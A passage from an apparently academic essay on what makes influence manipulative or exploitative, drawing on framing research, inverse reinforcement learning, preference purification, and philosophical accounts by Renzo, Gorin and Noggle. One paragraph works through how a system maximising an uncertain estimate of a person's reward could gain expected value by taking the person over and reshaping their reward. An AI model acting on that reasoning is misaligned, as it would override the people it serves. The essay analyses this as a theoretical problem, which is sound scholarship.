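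Flusberg, Holmes and colleagues (2024) take this further in a review of framing research, treating framing effects as a sensible response to messages that communicate different information. Leong (2018) found that speakers who were cooperating with their listeners chose informative frames. In the disease experiment the researchers chose the frame, so it carried no such information, but the participants had a lifetime's experience of speakers who choose their words for a reason. That experience doesn't fully justify their choices, because a hint about what the speaker regards as normal would have to be very important to justify a swing from 72% to 22% when participants were told how many lives were at stake.

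A dishonest speaker can exploit the listener's inference. Suppose a treatment has a better record than any alternative, and a doctor who wants to steer a patient away from it says only that a quarter of patients die. The statement is true, but it suggests that the death rate is unusually high. A patient who draws that conclusion has reasoned well, because people normally interpret one another this way. The recipient of a convincing bank message may also have reasoned well from the evidence on the screen. If we look for exploitation only where the target breaks a rule of rationality, we will miss both cases.

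The demand for consistency also falls short when people plainly break a rule. Infante, Lecouteux and Sugden (2016), in *Preference purification and the inner rational agent*, discuss an experiment in which Kahneman, Jack Knetsch and Richard Thaler asked students to value coffee mugs. The researchers gave some students a mug and asked whether they would sell it at each of a range of prices. They asked others to choose between a mug and each of the same amounts of money. Every student faced the same final outcomes, but the median valuation was $7.12 among the sellers and $3.12 among the choosers. It is hard to believe that both are right. But we can't tell from the demand for consistency alone whether $7.12 is too high or $3.12 is too low, so we can't tell whether a salesperson who moves someone from one figure to the other has exploited or corrected them.

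People can reasonably dispute the rules themselves as well. In a puzzle devised by the economist Maurice Allais, there are two situations with two gambles each:

- In the first situation, Gamble 1 gives $500,000 for certain. Gamble 2 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing.
- In the second situation, Gamble 3 gives an 11% chance of $500,000 and otherwise nothing. Gamble 4 gives a 10% chance of $2,500,000 and otherwise nothing.

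Many people prefer Gamble 1 to Gamble 2 and Gamble 4 to Gamble 3, which violates expected utility theory. Suppose u(500) is the value a person puts on $500,000, and so on. Preferring Gamble 1 means that u(500) > 0.1u(2,500) + 0.89u(500) + 0.01u(0), which simplifies to 0.11u(500) > 0.1u(2,500) + 0.01u(0). Preferring Gamble 4 gives the reverse inequality, so no set of values can satisfy both.

The statistician Leonard Savage, who had based his own theory on the expected utility axioms, chose Gambles 1 and 4 when he first saw the puzzle. He then redescribed the gambles as a draw from 100 numbered tickets. In each situation, tickets 12 to 100 pay the same whichever gamble a person takes, so he decided that only the other eleven should matter. He concluded that his first answer was a mistake. Another person might keep the preference and give up the axiom. Savage thought people had to make that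 decision by reflection, and that deduction would be of little help. When Paul Slovic and Tversky argued with participants about the puzzle in 1974, some of them changed their minds about which answer was rational.

### One choice, three explanations

An observer could watch what people do and try to infer what they want, instead of telling them how to reason. AI researchers call this *inverse reinforcement learning*. The observer infers a *reward function*, which assigns a number to each action in each situation according to how much the person values it. The observer could then use this function to tell when an influence had led the person away from their own goals.

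Even if we assume that a person chooses expertly, their behaviour fixes the reward only up to a "state-dependent potential", according to *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026). This means that bonuses for reaching certain situations can be added to the reward without changing the person's behaviour, as long as matching deductions later cancel them out. If the person may be choosing badly, behaviour alone puts no limit on what the reward could be, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017).

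They divide a person into a reward function R and a *planner* p, which represents all the person's rationality, irrationality and biases. The planner turns a reward function into a *policy*, a rule that gives an action in every situation. A planner and a reward function are compatible with the person if p(R) = π, where π is the policy the person actually follows.

Suppose that someone chooses fruit over cake. At least three explanations fit:

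| Explanation | Reward for fruit | Reward for cake | What the planner does | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rational planner with reward R | 1 | 0 | Takes the option with the highest reward | Fruit |
| Anti-rational planner with reward −R | −1 | 0 | Takes the option with the lowest reward | Fruit |
| Indifferent planner with zero reward | 0 | 0 | Takes fruit whatever the rewards are | Fruit |

A host who wants to please this guest tomorrow should serve fruit if the guest is rational and cake if the guest is anti-rational, and can serve either if the guest is indifferent. Further observation won't settle which of these the guest is. However complicated a person's policy is, we can define a reward that is 1 for whatever the person does in each situation and 0 for everything else. A rational planner with that reward will reproduce the policy, as will an anti-rational planner with the opposite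 reward and an indifferent planner with the policy built in. The problem remains even if the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, as Armstrong and Mindermann assume.

In physics this would hardly matter. *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* compares it to having two theories that always make the same predictions, where anyone who only wants predictions can use either. With preferences, we also need to know which outcome would be good for the person.

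A helper who doesn't know a person's reward function can serve them badly. *Regret* is the difference between the best result the person could have had, judged by their reward function, and the result they got. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an earlier theorem to show that whatever a helper does, some possible reward function makes the regret at least half its maximum possible value. For example, if the guest's reward is 1 for either fruit or cake and −1 for the other, and the host doesn't know which is which, serving the wrong one gives a regret of 2. Tossing a coin gives an average regret of 1 in either case, and no other method guarantees less.

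### Why simplicity does not help

When several theories fit the same data, scientists usually prefer the simplest. The theory that people consistently pursue the opposite of what they want seems very complicated. Armstrong and Mindermann tested this intuition using *Kolmogorov complexity*, which measures how complicated something is by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it.

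The shortest program that describes a planner and reward compatible with the person needs only a few more lines to run the planner on the reward and produce the policy. A few more lines will turn the policy into the rational, anti-rational or indifferent explanation from the fruit example, so each of these is nearly as simple as the simplest explanation. An explanation that most of us would accept can also be reversed. If p and R produce the policy, then so do −p and −R, where −p is the planner that treats every reward as if it were its negative. The two minus signs add almost nothing to the length of the program, so we can't use simplicity to distinguish what a person wants from its exact opposite.

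Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that a reasonable explanation is much more complicated than the three crude ones. It would have to specify the size of each bias in each situation and explain, for example, why anchoring seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The rest of the argument depends on measuring an explanation's length in a reasonable programming language. Otherwise, someone could invent a language in which the correct explanation is a single symbol, though they would need to know that explanation already.

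Suppose the recipient of the bank message normally guards the $500 in their account but sends it to the fraudster when the text arrives. We would say that the recipient always wants to keep the money and that the message defeated their planning. But the behaviour is equally consistent with a perfectly rational recipient who wants to keep the money except after a text of this kind, when they want a stranger to have it. Armstrong and Mindermann construct a "twisted" reward function like this in an appendix. They propose that someone *overrides* a person's reward function by putting them in a situation where their behaviour leads to high regret. If the recipient always wanted to keep the money, the regret is $500 and the fraudster overrode their reward function. Under the twisted reward function, the regret is zero and the fraudster helped the recipient get what they wanted.

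Even with the right reward function, this test has no neutral baseline, so anyone who could make a person perfectly rational and doesn't do so also counts as overriding them. Conversely, someone who takes over an irrational person's decisions can reduce that person's regret. Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their formalism does not yet capture mental integrity or self-determination, which many people would say the takeover violates.

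A system that maximises an uncertain estimate of a person's reward might even have a reason to twist that reward. Suppose that the best result available under the person's real reward function is worth 0.5, and that the system assigns a 1% probability to the idea that people really want whatever it makes them pursue. It finds a goal so easy that a person in its power would achieve the full value of 1, while the value under their real reward function would fall to 0.499. The expected value of taking over is 0.01 × 1 + 0.99 × 0.499, or about 0.504, which is more than 0.5, so the system does better by taking over.

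### Looking inside, and sharing assumptions

An obvious reply is to look at how people make decisions as well as what they decide. Armstrong and Mindermann consider Alice, playing poker against Bob. She has a strong hand, but Bob has been betting very confidently. Alice calls, so they will compare hands. She may want to win money and think, based on the cards, that she probably has the better hand. Or she may want to charm Bob by letting him win and think, based on his confidence, that he has the better hand. The two rewards are exact opposites here, and Alice is rational in both cases.

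If Alice were a computer program, we could read the code and see whether she calls when her estimated chance of winning is above or below one half. We would be relying on the variable called "chance of winning" to really stand for the chance of winning. But nobody has labelled the parts of a human brain. The brain may well contain the information we need, but finding it requires a theory of which brain states count as wanting and which as believing.

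People constantly judge what others want and when others are being foolish, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share *normative assumptions*, which are beliefs about which rewards are likely and what roughly rational behaviour looks like. They argue that nobody could learn these assumptions from observation alone, and see this as a case of David Hume's point that what ought to be doesn't follow from what is. Evolution can't provide the assumptions either. Some researchers suggest that biases might be good strategies for our ancestors' environments, but Armstrong and Mindermann reply that this would help only if people roughly aimed at what evolution selects for, which they don't.

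Inference from behaviour is still useful despite this result. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) surveys work showing that a wrong model of how people choose can lead to large errors about their rewards, and that improving the model reduces the errors. But researchers improved the models by building in more of what they knew about human behaviour. The bank message requires only the very modest assumption that people don't suddenly want to give their savings to strangers. Shared assumptions are less reliable where cultures differ, or where people's accounts of their own values vary with the order of the questions.

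### The inner rational agent

For decades, economists assumed that people have stable preferences and reveal them by choosing. Experiments like the one with the mugs undermined that assumption. Many behavioural economists responded by treating inconsistent choices as mistakes and trying to reconstruct what the person would have chosen without them. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, who defends this method, calls it *preference purification*. Thaler and Cass Sunstein rely on it in *Nudge* when they promise to make people better off "as judged by themselves", by which they mean as people would judge with full attention, complete information, unlimited cognitive abilities and complete self-control.

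Infante and colleagues argue that this method tacitly treats a person as an *inner rational agent*, with complete and consistent preferences, inside a shell of ordinary psychology that distorts its decisions. An exploit would then be easy to define as an influence that works on the shell and frustrates the agent. But nobody has explained how the inner agent reasons or where it gets its preferences. Infante and colleagues also doubt that we can identify it with the slow, reflective thinking that psychologists call System 2. That system evolved later, as an addition to faster and more automatic processes, and there is no obvious reason why it should be able to make every decision without them.

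Their main argument is a thought experiment. Joe chooses between cream cake and fruit in a cafeteria by taking whichever is more prominent on the counter. SuperReasoner has Joe's feelings, but also Einstein's intelligence, a supercomputer's memory, Gandhi's self-control and knowledge of every published fact. He knows exactly how good the fruit is for his health and how much he would enjoy the cake. If these considerations don't settle which is better overall, he can take the more prominent item, as Joe does, without breaking any principle of sound reasoning. He could also invent a fixed preference to be consistent, but that preference would not be evidence of what Joe had wanted all along.

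The argument works only if reasons sometimes fail to settle a choice, which is plausible for a choice between cake and fruit. According to a post on an LSE blog, desires for things like health and tastiness are vague, and there may be several permissible ways of trading one off against the other, so a person can choose differently on different days without making a mistake. Infante and colleagues accept that some mistakes are clear enough. For example, when energy suppliers sell an identical product under complicated tariffs, it is safe to assume that customers would rather pay less.

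The reply *The econ within or the econ above* argues that economists can purify preferences without supposing that a perfect reasoner is hidden inside anyone. It bases purification on structural rationality, which concerns whether a person's attitudes fit together, rather than on procedural rationality, which concerns how the person reasons. This answers the charge of bad psychology, but the mug experiment is still a problem, because a person could make their attitudes fit together by settling on $3.12, $7.12 or a figure in between.

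### Welfare without hidden preferences

Bernheim and Rangel (2008), in *Beyond Revealed Preference*, try to do without hidden preferences. They regard preferences as useful devices for predicting behaviour and judge welfare directly from choices. In their framework, a choice situation consists of a set of available objects and an *ancillary condition*. An ancillary condition is a feature, such as the order of the options or the time of day, that may affect the choice but that an outside planner treats as irrelevant to the person's welfare.

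They then define an *unambiguous choice relation*, written P*. Roughly, x P* y means that the person never chooses y when x is available, whatever the ancillary conditions. If the person's choices conflict, P* doesn't rank the options. P* also has no cycles. If x P* y, y P* z and z P* x all held, a person offered all three options would have to choose one, but each would be ruled out by the availability of another.

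We can treat the two median mug valuations as one student's, although they came from different groups. This student prefers the mug to $3 and $8 to the mug, whether selling or choosing. At $5, the student keeps the mug when selling but takes the money when choosing. The framework can therefore say only that the mug is worth between $3.12 and $7.12 to the student. Paying $9 for the mug contradicts the student's choices in both roles, but paying $7 instead of $4 because of someone's framing does not, even if the framing was a deliberate trick.

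The framework also depends heavily on which choices it includes. If we counted the $9 purchase itself, the student would have chosen the mug over $9 at least once, and the objection to the purchase would disappear. If the circumstances varied enough, nearly every comparison could become ambiguous. Bernheim and Rangel therefore allow analysts to exclude some choice situations, such as those that "confuse or manipulate the decision maker". That is reasonable for economists measuring welfare, but a definition of manipulation based on observed choices would be circular if it first had to exclude the manipulated ones.

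In a later paper, *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2016), Bernheim sees a similar circularity in much of the literature, where economists identify mistakes by comparing choices with "true preferences" and then infer the true preferences from choices that are not mistakes. He avoids this by distinguishing judgements about what people care about for its own sake from judgements about how to get it. In his example, Norma likes bananas best, then apples, then pears. She chooses a yellow box over a red one because she remembers seeing bananas in it, but the yellow box contains pears and the red one apples. We can call her choice of box mistaken without questioning her taste in fruit.

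This works for the bank message, because the recipient was wrong about what paying would achieve, but it gives no way to criticise an influence that changes Norma's taste in fruit while leaving her well informed about the boxes. Bernheim says that economics gives no objective grounds for overruling what people value for its own sake. He also doubts that we have settled preferences, and thinks it more likely that we weigh the different aspects of our experience afresh when we have to choose. If so, a persuader who affects the weighing need not be overriding any earlier judgment.

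Lecouteux and Mitrouchev (2026), in *Inferring welfare from inconsistent choices*, conclude that theorists who infer a person's welfare from conflicting choices must state the values they rely on. Anyone who wants a substitute for the mind's missing specification must do the same. Evolutionary history can show that a response has lost its usual connection with the world, but someone has to decide which evolved functions are worth protecting. Rules of reasoning can expose a contradiction once we have decided which rules bind people, but we must also decide which of the conflicting judgements should give way. A record of choices can show that an influence produced unusual behaviour, but whether that behaviour was a failure depends on what we assume the person wanted.

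## Influence that bypasses rational agency

The bypass account of manipulation seems to need no assumption about what a person wants, because it concerns how a decision was influenced, not whether the decision was good. In *Do Manipulators Always Threaten Rationality?*, Gorin (2014) says this is the dominant view of manipulation among philosophers, if there is one, although he thinks it is false. He describes the capacity to respond to reasons as including the abilities to revise beliefs by the ordinary rules of logic, judge options against one's beliefs and values, adjust those beliefs and values after learning something new, and act on one's conclusions.

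The view that manipulation bypasses rational agency explains why it seems so different from rational persuasion, which works through that agency. But "bypassing" can mean several things, and philosophers have repeatedly revised the view in response to counterexamples.

### Going around reason altogether

An influence literally bypasses reason when the person's reasoning plays no part in it. The philosopher Alfred Mele imagined an academic called Beth, whose dean wishes she worked harder. The dean hires psychologists who find out what motivates her and then brainwash her. They implant the attitudes of a highly productive scholar and remove the values that held her back. Patrick Todd's encyclopedia entry *Manipulation* describes an even more direct case, in which neuroscientists put a chip in a man's brain and give him desires by remote control.

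Real examples are harder to find. Subliminal advertising would be one if a hidden message to drink Coke could send people to the shop without their thinking about it, but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes the powers of subliminal advertising, hypnosis and conditioning as almost certainly exaggerated. Robert Noggle's *Manipulative Actions* (1996) repeats a story about the psychologist B. F. Skinner, whose students supposedly got him to lecture from the hallway by paying attention to him only when he stepped towards the door.

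Eric Cave added unconscious motives to the list. He distinguishes *concerns*, which are conscious attitudes in favour of something, from motives that move people without their awareness. He calls influencing someone through the unconscious kind *motive manipulation*. In one of his examples, two people are on their way to a play that one of them has grudgingly agreed to see. The reluctant one stirs up the other's suppressed compulsion to check the stove, so they turn back and miss the play. Cave does not claim that all manipulation is like this.

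Manipulation clearly doesn't have to bypass reasoning. Guilt trips and peer pressure are standard examples of manipulation, but their targets still reason. When Irving makes Tonya feel guilty about her plans, she may think about them harder than before. A teenager who smokes because friends would otherwise sneer has weighed a real consequence of refusing. The recipient of the bank message also read it, believed it and worked out what to do. Like a defence that monitors only a program's control flow, an account that requires a literal bypass would catch the brain chip but miss nearly all the manipulation that people practise on one another.

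### Influence the target does not notice

A more promising version requires only that the influence escape *conscious* reasoning. The political theorist Alan Ware suggested in 1981 that the target of manipulation doesn't know or understand how someone is influencing them. Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum popularized the idea in 2019 by defining manipulation as hidden influence, which the target is not aware of and could not easily become aware of. The second condition matters because people overlook many things in plain view, such as an advertisement they walk past every day.

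This version suits tricks that rely on fast, automatic mental processes, including many framing effects. It also covers gaslighting, in which someone makes a victim doubt their own judgement. It explains why such influence seems to threaten autonomy, since people cannot scrutinise an influence they cannot detect. The bank message fits too, because the recipient could see the deadline but not that a thief had invented it.

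Open nagging is a counterexample to the view that manipulation must be hidden. A teenager who asks for a new phone at every meal hides nothing, and the parent could describe the method accurately while giving in to it. Radim Belohrad tried to save the view by locating the secrecy in the manipulator's intention. He argues that manipulators always pretend to want something other than what they really want, as Iago does when he poses as Othello's friend. But the teenager's intention is as plain as the method. Gregory Whitfield requires only that manipulators use methods that obscure their intentions and let them deny having them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, however, nagging and peer pressure don't seem to need deniability to work or to count as manipulation. Klenk (2021) makes the objection in the subtitle of *(Online) manipulation*, which describes manipulation as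 "sometimes hidden, always careless".

Some hidden influence may not be manipulation either. Todd adapts an example from Joel Rudinow, in which a man at a fork in the road gets a dollar for every car that reaches Minsk. When drivers ask him the way to Pinsk, he sends them to Minsk. They don't know what he is doing, but Todd suspects they would complain of being duped, not manipulated. He suggests that the trick is too unsophisticated, because the man knows nothing special about the drivers and relies on people's general tendency to believe directions. However, a fraudster who sends the same text to thousands of strangers knows nothing special about them either. Knowledge of the victim seems to reflect an attacker's skill, but it does not settle whether the attacker has exploited anyone.

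### Non-rational influence and emotion

Joseph Raz wrote that manipulation "perverts the way that person reaches decisions, forms preferences, or adopts goals". This suggests a third version, on which the target does deliberate, and may know exactly what is going on, but the manipulator introduces something non-rational into the deliberation. Nagging now seems to count, since repeating a request doesn't make the phone any more useful. (The parent might reply that peace at dinner is an excellent reason to buy one.)

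People influence one another by non-rational means all the time, often innocently, which is a problem for defining manipulation as influence that bypasses reason. A photograph of a diseased lung on a cigarette packet adds no information for a smoker who already knows the medical facts. It works by arousing disgust or fear, yet most people don't regard such warnings as manipulative. The definition would also count dressing up for a job interview as manipulation, since one well-dressed morning reveals little about how a person behaves for the rest of the year. Even moral argument would be suspect, because asking someone to imagine being on the receiving end of their own conduct appeals to their feelings at least as much as to facts.

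Todd discusses the similar case of a man who wears cologne on a date. One of his explanations for why this seems harmless is that people who go on dates know and accept that the other person will try to be attractive. That may well be right, but it relies on the consent account, since it excuses the man because of what the other person has accepted. Calling all these things manipulation, and some manipulation harmless, would still leave open which kind is exploitative.

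Some non-rational influence is also unavoidable. A surgeon has to describe an operation by its survival rate or its death rate, and even a surgeon who gives both must give one first. Some defenders of *nudges*, which are subtle changes to how people encounter a choice, conclude that deliberately picking the wording isn't manipulative. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy has a good answer. Passengers on a packed subway car can't help bumping into each other, but that does not entitle Jones to bump a rival for the same job out of the door just before it closes. Similarly, we can criticise a surgeon for choosing a misleading order, but a ban on non-rational influence would put every surgeon at fault, since each has to choose some order.

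The obvious fix is to stop treating emotion as the opposite of reason. Fear is often a good response to danger, and a frightening photograph in a health warning may help a smoker take seriously a risk they knew about but ignored. If such emotions are part of our capacity to respond to reasons, the warning engages that capacity instead of bypassing it.

But the bank message also works by fear. It frightens the recipient about their money much as the photograph frightens the smoker about their lungs, and both may prompt action without much further thought. Smoking really is dangerous, though, whereas nothing was going to happen to the bank account. An account of exploitation that considered only how a message affects the mind would have to treat the two alike, so we also have to ask whether the fear was warranted.

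### Influence that damages reasoning

Other philosophers therefore say that manipulators harm the target's reasoning rather than avoid it. Jason Hanna proposed in 2015 that at least some manipulation is the intentional use of non-rational means that affect the target's deliberation "for the worse". On this view, the health warning is acceptable if it helps the smoker deliberate better. The proposal depends on what makes deliberation worse, and Gorin tests three answers, each on a case of his own.

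One answer is that the manipulator creates a state of mind in which the target can't reason properly. The compulsion to check the stove is one such state. Public panic is another, if officials frighten people through a compliant press and then offer a law that increases the officials' own power as a security measure. But some manipulators only take advantage of an existing weakness. In Gorin's example, Ms Jackson is 90 and has perhaps six months to live. She wants an expensive treatment for a minor ailment because she believes that nothing that might improve her health or extend her life is futile. Her doctor thinks the treatment would be wasted on her and has already decided to refuse it, but he doesn't want to hurt her feelings. So he tells her, truthfully, that 10 percent of patients do not survive it, and leaves her to work out that 90 percent do. Ms Jackson decides that the treatment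 is too risky. She is calm throughout, and the doctor causes no compulsion or panic.

Perhaps deliberation gets worse when it stops serving the person's own ends. Ms Jackson's reasoning is supposed to get her the care she values, and the doctor's choice of words prevented that. Gorin's first objection to this answer is a case in which a doctor uses the same framing effect to help a severely depressed patient make the decision that she thinks is right on reflection. Gorin calls this manipulation but doesn't think it is wrong, so the case is a problem for a definition of manipulation and much less of one for an account of exploitation.

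His second objection is more troubling. Jacques believes that life would be meaningless without God, and that nobody has a reason to go on with a meaningless life. He also believes in God, so he is content to live. His cousin James, who stands to inherit his money, collects the strongest arguments for atheism he can find and presents them to Jacques. Jacques thinks them over, accepts them and kills himself, having reasoned properly given what he believed and valued.

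The remaining answer is that reasoning should guide people towards what they really have reason to do, even when they don't recognise those reasons. On this view, James did subvert his cousin Jacques's reasoning, assuming that the absence of God is not a good reason to die. James didn't have to give him any bad arguments, because Jacques already mistakenly believed that it was a good reason.

### Turning a person's reasoning against them

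Massimo Renzo has developed the most detailed account of this type. *Manipulation and liability to defensive harm* (Renzo 2021) starts from the observation that drugging someone or hitting them on the head also stops them from responding to reasons, yet nobody would call that manipulation. Manipulators need the victim's reasoning to keep working. Tom Sawyer pretends to enjoy painting a fence, and his friends therefore decide for themselves to spend the afternoon painting it.

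Renzo explains what goes wrong by distinguishing a person's *actual reasons* from their *apparent reasons*, which are the reasons they seem to have from where they stand. The manipulator intentionally drives the two apart. When deception is the means, the result takes one of two forms:

- The victim has reason not to do something, and the manipulator gets them to do it.
- The victim has reason to do something, and the manipulator gets them to do it for the wrong reasons. For instance, someone might persuade a colleague to support an anti-discrimination policy purely to impress the boss.

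People deciding what to do try to act on their actual reasons. If someone has replaced those reasons with false ones, trying harder leads the victim further astray. In a 2025 paper quoted by the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Renzo describes this as exploiting people's capacity for practical agency to undermine their own efforts to respond to reasons. The bank message is a good example, because a conscientious recipient acted on it at once, while one who didn't care about money would have ignored it.

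Renzo tests his account on three versions of a story. In the first, Al dislikes Clint and gives Bianca overwhelming but false evidence that Clint is about to set off a bomb. Bianca reasonably concludes that she must kill him. In the second, odd lighting creates an optical illusion that gives her equally strong evidence. In the third, Al persuades Bianca in good faith after making an honest and reasonable mistake. Renzo counts only the first as manipulation. He requires an intention, so a maid who accidentally left Desdemona's handkerchief in Cassio's room would mislead Othello without manipulating him.

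Sarah Buss argued in 2005 that manipulated people act just as autonomously as people whom natural events have misled. Renzo is willing to grant this. Bianca thinks equally well in every version of the case, and Renzo allows that she is equally responsible for what she does. The versions differ in what Al owes her. When he misleads her on purpose, he wrongs her and so has a duty to protect her from the consequences. If Clint could then save himself by killing either Al or Bianca, he ought to kill Al.

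A complete examination of Bianca's brain might not reveal which of the three stories she was in, because nothing in her malfunctions in any of them. Her mind has no counterpart to the weird state that Dullien describes in software. She is a victim of manipulation because her reasons don't match the world and somebody arranged the mismatch. Renzo's version of the bypass account is therefore mostly about what lies outside the mind, although the account began as a claim about what happens inside it.

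Renzo also limits his account to misleading people about their reasons, which he separates from two other practices that people call manipulation. One is changing people's circumstances, as when an army uses civilians as human shields and so gives the enemy a new and real reason not to shoot. The other is implanting new values, as when people brainwash child soldiers. He doubts that all three are the same kind of thing.

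Both exclusions leave gaps. Open nagging is more like the human shields than Al's lie, because the teenager really has made refusal unpleasant and the parent isn't mistaken about that. The child soldiers are close to the cases that worried Byrnes, where influence changes what a person wants. Renzo concedes that it can be hard to tell whether someone has given a person new values or confused them about what their old ones require.

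### Manipulating with good arguments

Gorin thinks people can manipulate someone by giving them good reasons and helping them to act well on those reasons. Every version that mentions damage to reasoning implies that this is impossible. Gorin draws on the philosopher Claudia Mills, who wrote that manipulators treat reasons as "causal levers" and care only about whether they work. Mills concluded that manipulators pass off bad reasons as good ones. But a good reason can work better than a bad one, and a manipulator who cares only about results will then use it.

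In one of Gorin's examples, a speaker plans to tell you an outrageous lie in two months. To make sure you will believe it, the speaker spends those months giving you sensible advice and sound arguments, and criticising other people when they lie. Then the speaker has to leave the country for good and never tells the lie. Although you have made good decisions for good reasons, Gorin thinks that if you found the plan in the speaker's diary, you could reasonably say the speaker had been manipulating you all along.

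In the other example, a presidential candidate named Green cares only about global warming and knows that she can't win by saying so. She adopts whichever other policies are most popular, argues for them well and wins. Then she pursues environmental policies that most of her voters oppose. Gorin stipulates that the popular policies were the right ones, so her voters had good reason to vote for her.

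These examples do less damage to an account of exploitation than to a definition of manipulation. The speaker who builds up trust for a future lie is like Dullien's attacker before the bit flip, storing and withdrawing pairs as any user might. If the speaker leaves before telling the lie, we can say that they prepared to exploit you but never did. Green's case is different because she got what she wanted. But her voters didn't know what mattered most to her, and many of them would have seen it as a reason to vote for someone else. If that was a genuine reason, Green stopped them from responding to it, and Renzo's account covers her after all.

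In 2018 Gorin proposed a definition that would include both examples. He described manipulation as a process of influence that "deliberately fails to track reasons", whether or not it harms the target's rationality. The speaker with the planned lie offered you sound arguments, but would presumably have switched to unsound ones if they had been better at winning your trust. Criticising the speaker for choosing arguments this way is plausible, but the same criticism would apply equally to a barrister who chooses arguments for their effect on the jury, even if all of them are sound and the jury reaches the correct verdict. If the listener comes away with true beliefs and acts well on them, it is hard to see what the speaker could have exploited in the listener's mind.

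A more everyday case is arguing honestly while leaving something out. *Is Rational Manipulation Permissible?* (2025) concerns a person who wants to persuade someone of a thesis, believes it is true and justified, and knows of further accurate information. Suppose this person expects the information to weaken the case and withholds it. On Renzo's account, we can't judge the omission until we know what effect the information would have had. If it was a good reason to doubt the thesis, the persuader has hidden one of the listener's actual reasons. If it would only have confused matters, leaving it out may have brought the listener's apparent and actual reasons closer together. Armstrong's well-meaning expert, who leaves things out to help the listener understand, is an example of the second case.

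Daniel Dennett took the opposite view to Gorin's. In a 2012 essay on Erasmus and spin doctors, he argued that influencing someone's decision is not manipulation so long as that person's rationality is involved. This is the literal bypass account, used to clear people instead of accusing them. It allows for adults' ability to evaluate and reject an argument, and it gives a believable verdict on the two months of sound advice. But it would also clear the sender of the bank message, who relied on the recipient's ability to draw the obvious conclusion from a threat.

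Kamphorst and Kalis (2014), in *Why having one's rationality openly exploited might be considered manipulation*, reply that many factors implicitly affect how people reason, and that others can manipulate those factors and so influence which reasons a person endorses. They conclude that an appeal to rationality isn't enough to separate manipulation from mere influence. Their point is sound, but it also raises a problem for Dennett's opponents, because if such factors affect every decision, their presence can't distinguish manipulation either. We need to know which of them make a person's reasoning go wrong, and by what standard.

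### Which reasons count

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's main objection to the views of Hanna, Gorin and Renzo is that "reason" has many senses, and their accounts are difficult to assess until someone says which reasons manipulators interfere with. The choice of sense makes a large difference to which cases count as exploitation. The table shows whether each of three victims responded well to their reasons under four of these senses. An account that uses a given sense would find exploitation only where the victim did not respond well in that sense.

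| Sense of "reason" | What it requires | Recipient of the bank message | Ms Jackson | Jacques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objective | The act is one that the person really has good reason to do | No | Perhaps, if the treatment was pointless | No, if life without God is worth living |
| Subjective | The act fits the person's own beliefs and values | Yes, given what the message led them to believe | No | Yes |
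| Procedural | The person reasoned soundly | Yes, if the message was convincing | No, if the wording alone changed her mind | Yes |
| Ecological | The person relied on a habit that suits its surroundings | No, because the fraud broke the usual link between bank messages and the truth | No, because the doctor broke the usual link between what speakers stress and what matters | Unclear |

*The Right to One's Own Reasons* (2025) combines two standards to criticise social media platforms. It argues that their algorithms often make people act for "nonreasons" and may erode their ability to recognise genuine ones. It also argues that personal autonomy requires people's reasons to cohere with their commitments and plans, while the algorithms invite them to act on reasons unrelated to either. Both criticisms will often apply to the same behaviour, but the standards can also conflict. Tricking Jacques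 out of killing himself would bring his conduct into line with his objective reasons but out of line with his commitments.

Another choice is how demanding to make the standard. Dowding and Oprea, in *Manipulation in Politics and Public Policy* (2024), complain that many philosophical accounts don't allow for how far actual people fall short of the rational ideal. If exploitation meant leaving someone less than perfectly rational, every adviser would be an exploiter, and so would every friend who failed to correct a bias. Hanna's phrase "for the worse" avoids this by comparing how a person deliberates under the influence with how the same person would have deliberated without it. Dowding and Oprea prefer to measure manipulation by degrees, using what they call a "hypothetical disclosure test".

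Renzo's own standard is a mixture, and it is better than any of the four on its own. To explain how manipulators mislead people, he asks what the victim has reason to do, given their own values and goals and their real circumstances. The recipient of the bank message values the money and is in no danger of losing access to it, so the fraudster exploited them. Ms Jackson values treatment and would probably have survived it, so the doctor exploited her too. It is harder to show that James exploited Jacques. If there is no God, then Jacques's own values gave him a reason to die, and James had only told him the truth. We can accept that James did not make his cousin's mind go wrong and still condemn him for deliberately bringing about a death for money.

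This mixture partly serves as a specification. The rule "Nobody shall deliberately set this person's apparent reasons against their actual ones" resembles the security property of Dullien's server, and it requires no blueprint of the mind. But someone had to choose the rule, and they chose it because it classified cases sensibly. Paykin and colleagues settled on their definition of an exploit in much the same way.

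But influence can also change the values on which this standard relies. After the psychologists have finished with Beth, she values hard work, and her long hours fit both her values and the facts. She responds perfectly to her reasons if we judge her by her new values. We could judge her by her old values instead, but then anyone whose values changed through honest reflection would also fail the standard. The objective sense doesn't help if Beth really did have good reason to work harder. The problem is that her own reasoning played no part in the change, which is what the literal bypass account objects to. So a defender of the bypass account needs two tests, one for influence that misleads people about their reasons and one for influence that changes their values without involving their judgement. Neither test would rule out open nagging that tires a parent into giving in without deceiving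 them.

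## Influence that leads a person into a mistake

Defenders of the bypass account have to decide which reasons a person ought to respond to. Another approach is to look at what the influencer thinks. The sender of the bank message knew the account was in no danger, so he was trying to produce a belief he considered false and a fear he considered groundless. We can fault him by his own standards without first working out how a mind is supposed to function.

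According to the mistake account, influence is exploitative when it works by leading a person into a faulty belief, desire, emotion or choice. The account overlaps with views about tracking reasons, since someone with a faulty belief will usually respond badly to their reasons. But in its best-known version, the influencer, not the target, sets the standard for what counts as faulty.

### Three levers

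Robert Noggle set out that version in *Manipulative Actions*. He pictures a manipulator adjusting a victim's "psychological levers", mainly belief, desire and emotion. Each lever has ideal settings that people try to reach. Someone acts manipulatively by trying to move another person's levers further from those settings.

| Lever | Ideal | Attempt to move someone away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Belief | The person's beliefs are true, and they attend to the relevant ones | A charity collects for a good cause without mentioning that most of the money goes on overheads |
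| Desire | The person most wants what they believe they have most reason to do | Satan reminds Christ, who is fasting, that he could turn stones into bread |
| Emotion | The emotion fits the facts and makes things stand out only as much as they matter | Jack reminds Jill that she may lose her job, so that she will be too anxious to resist his holiday plans |

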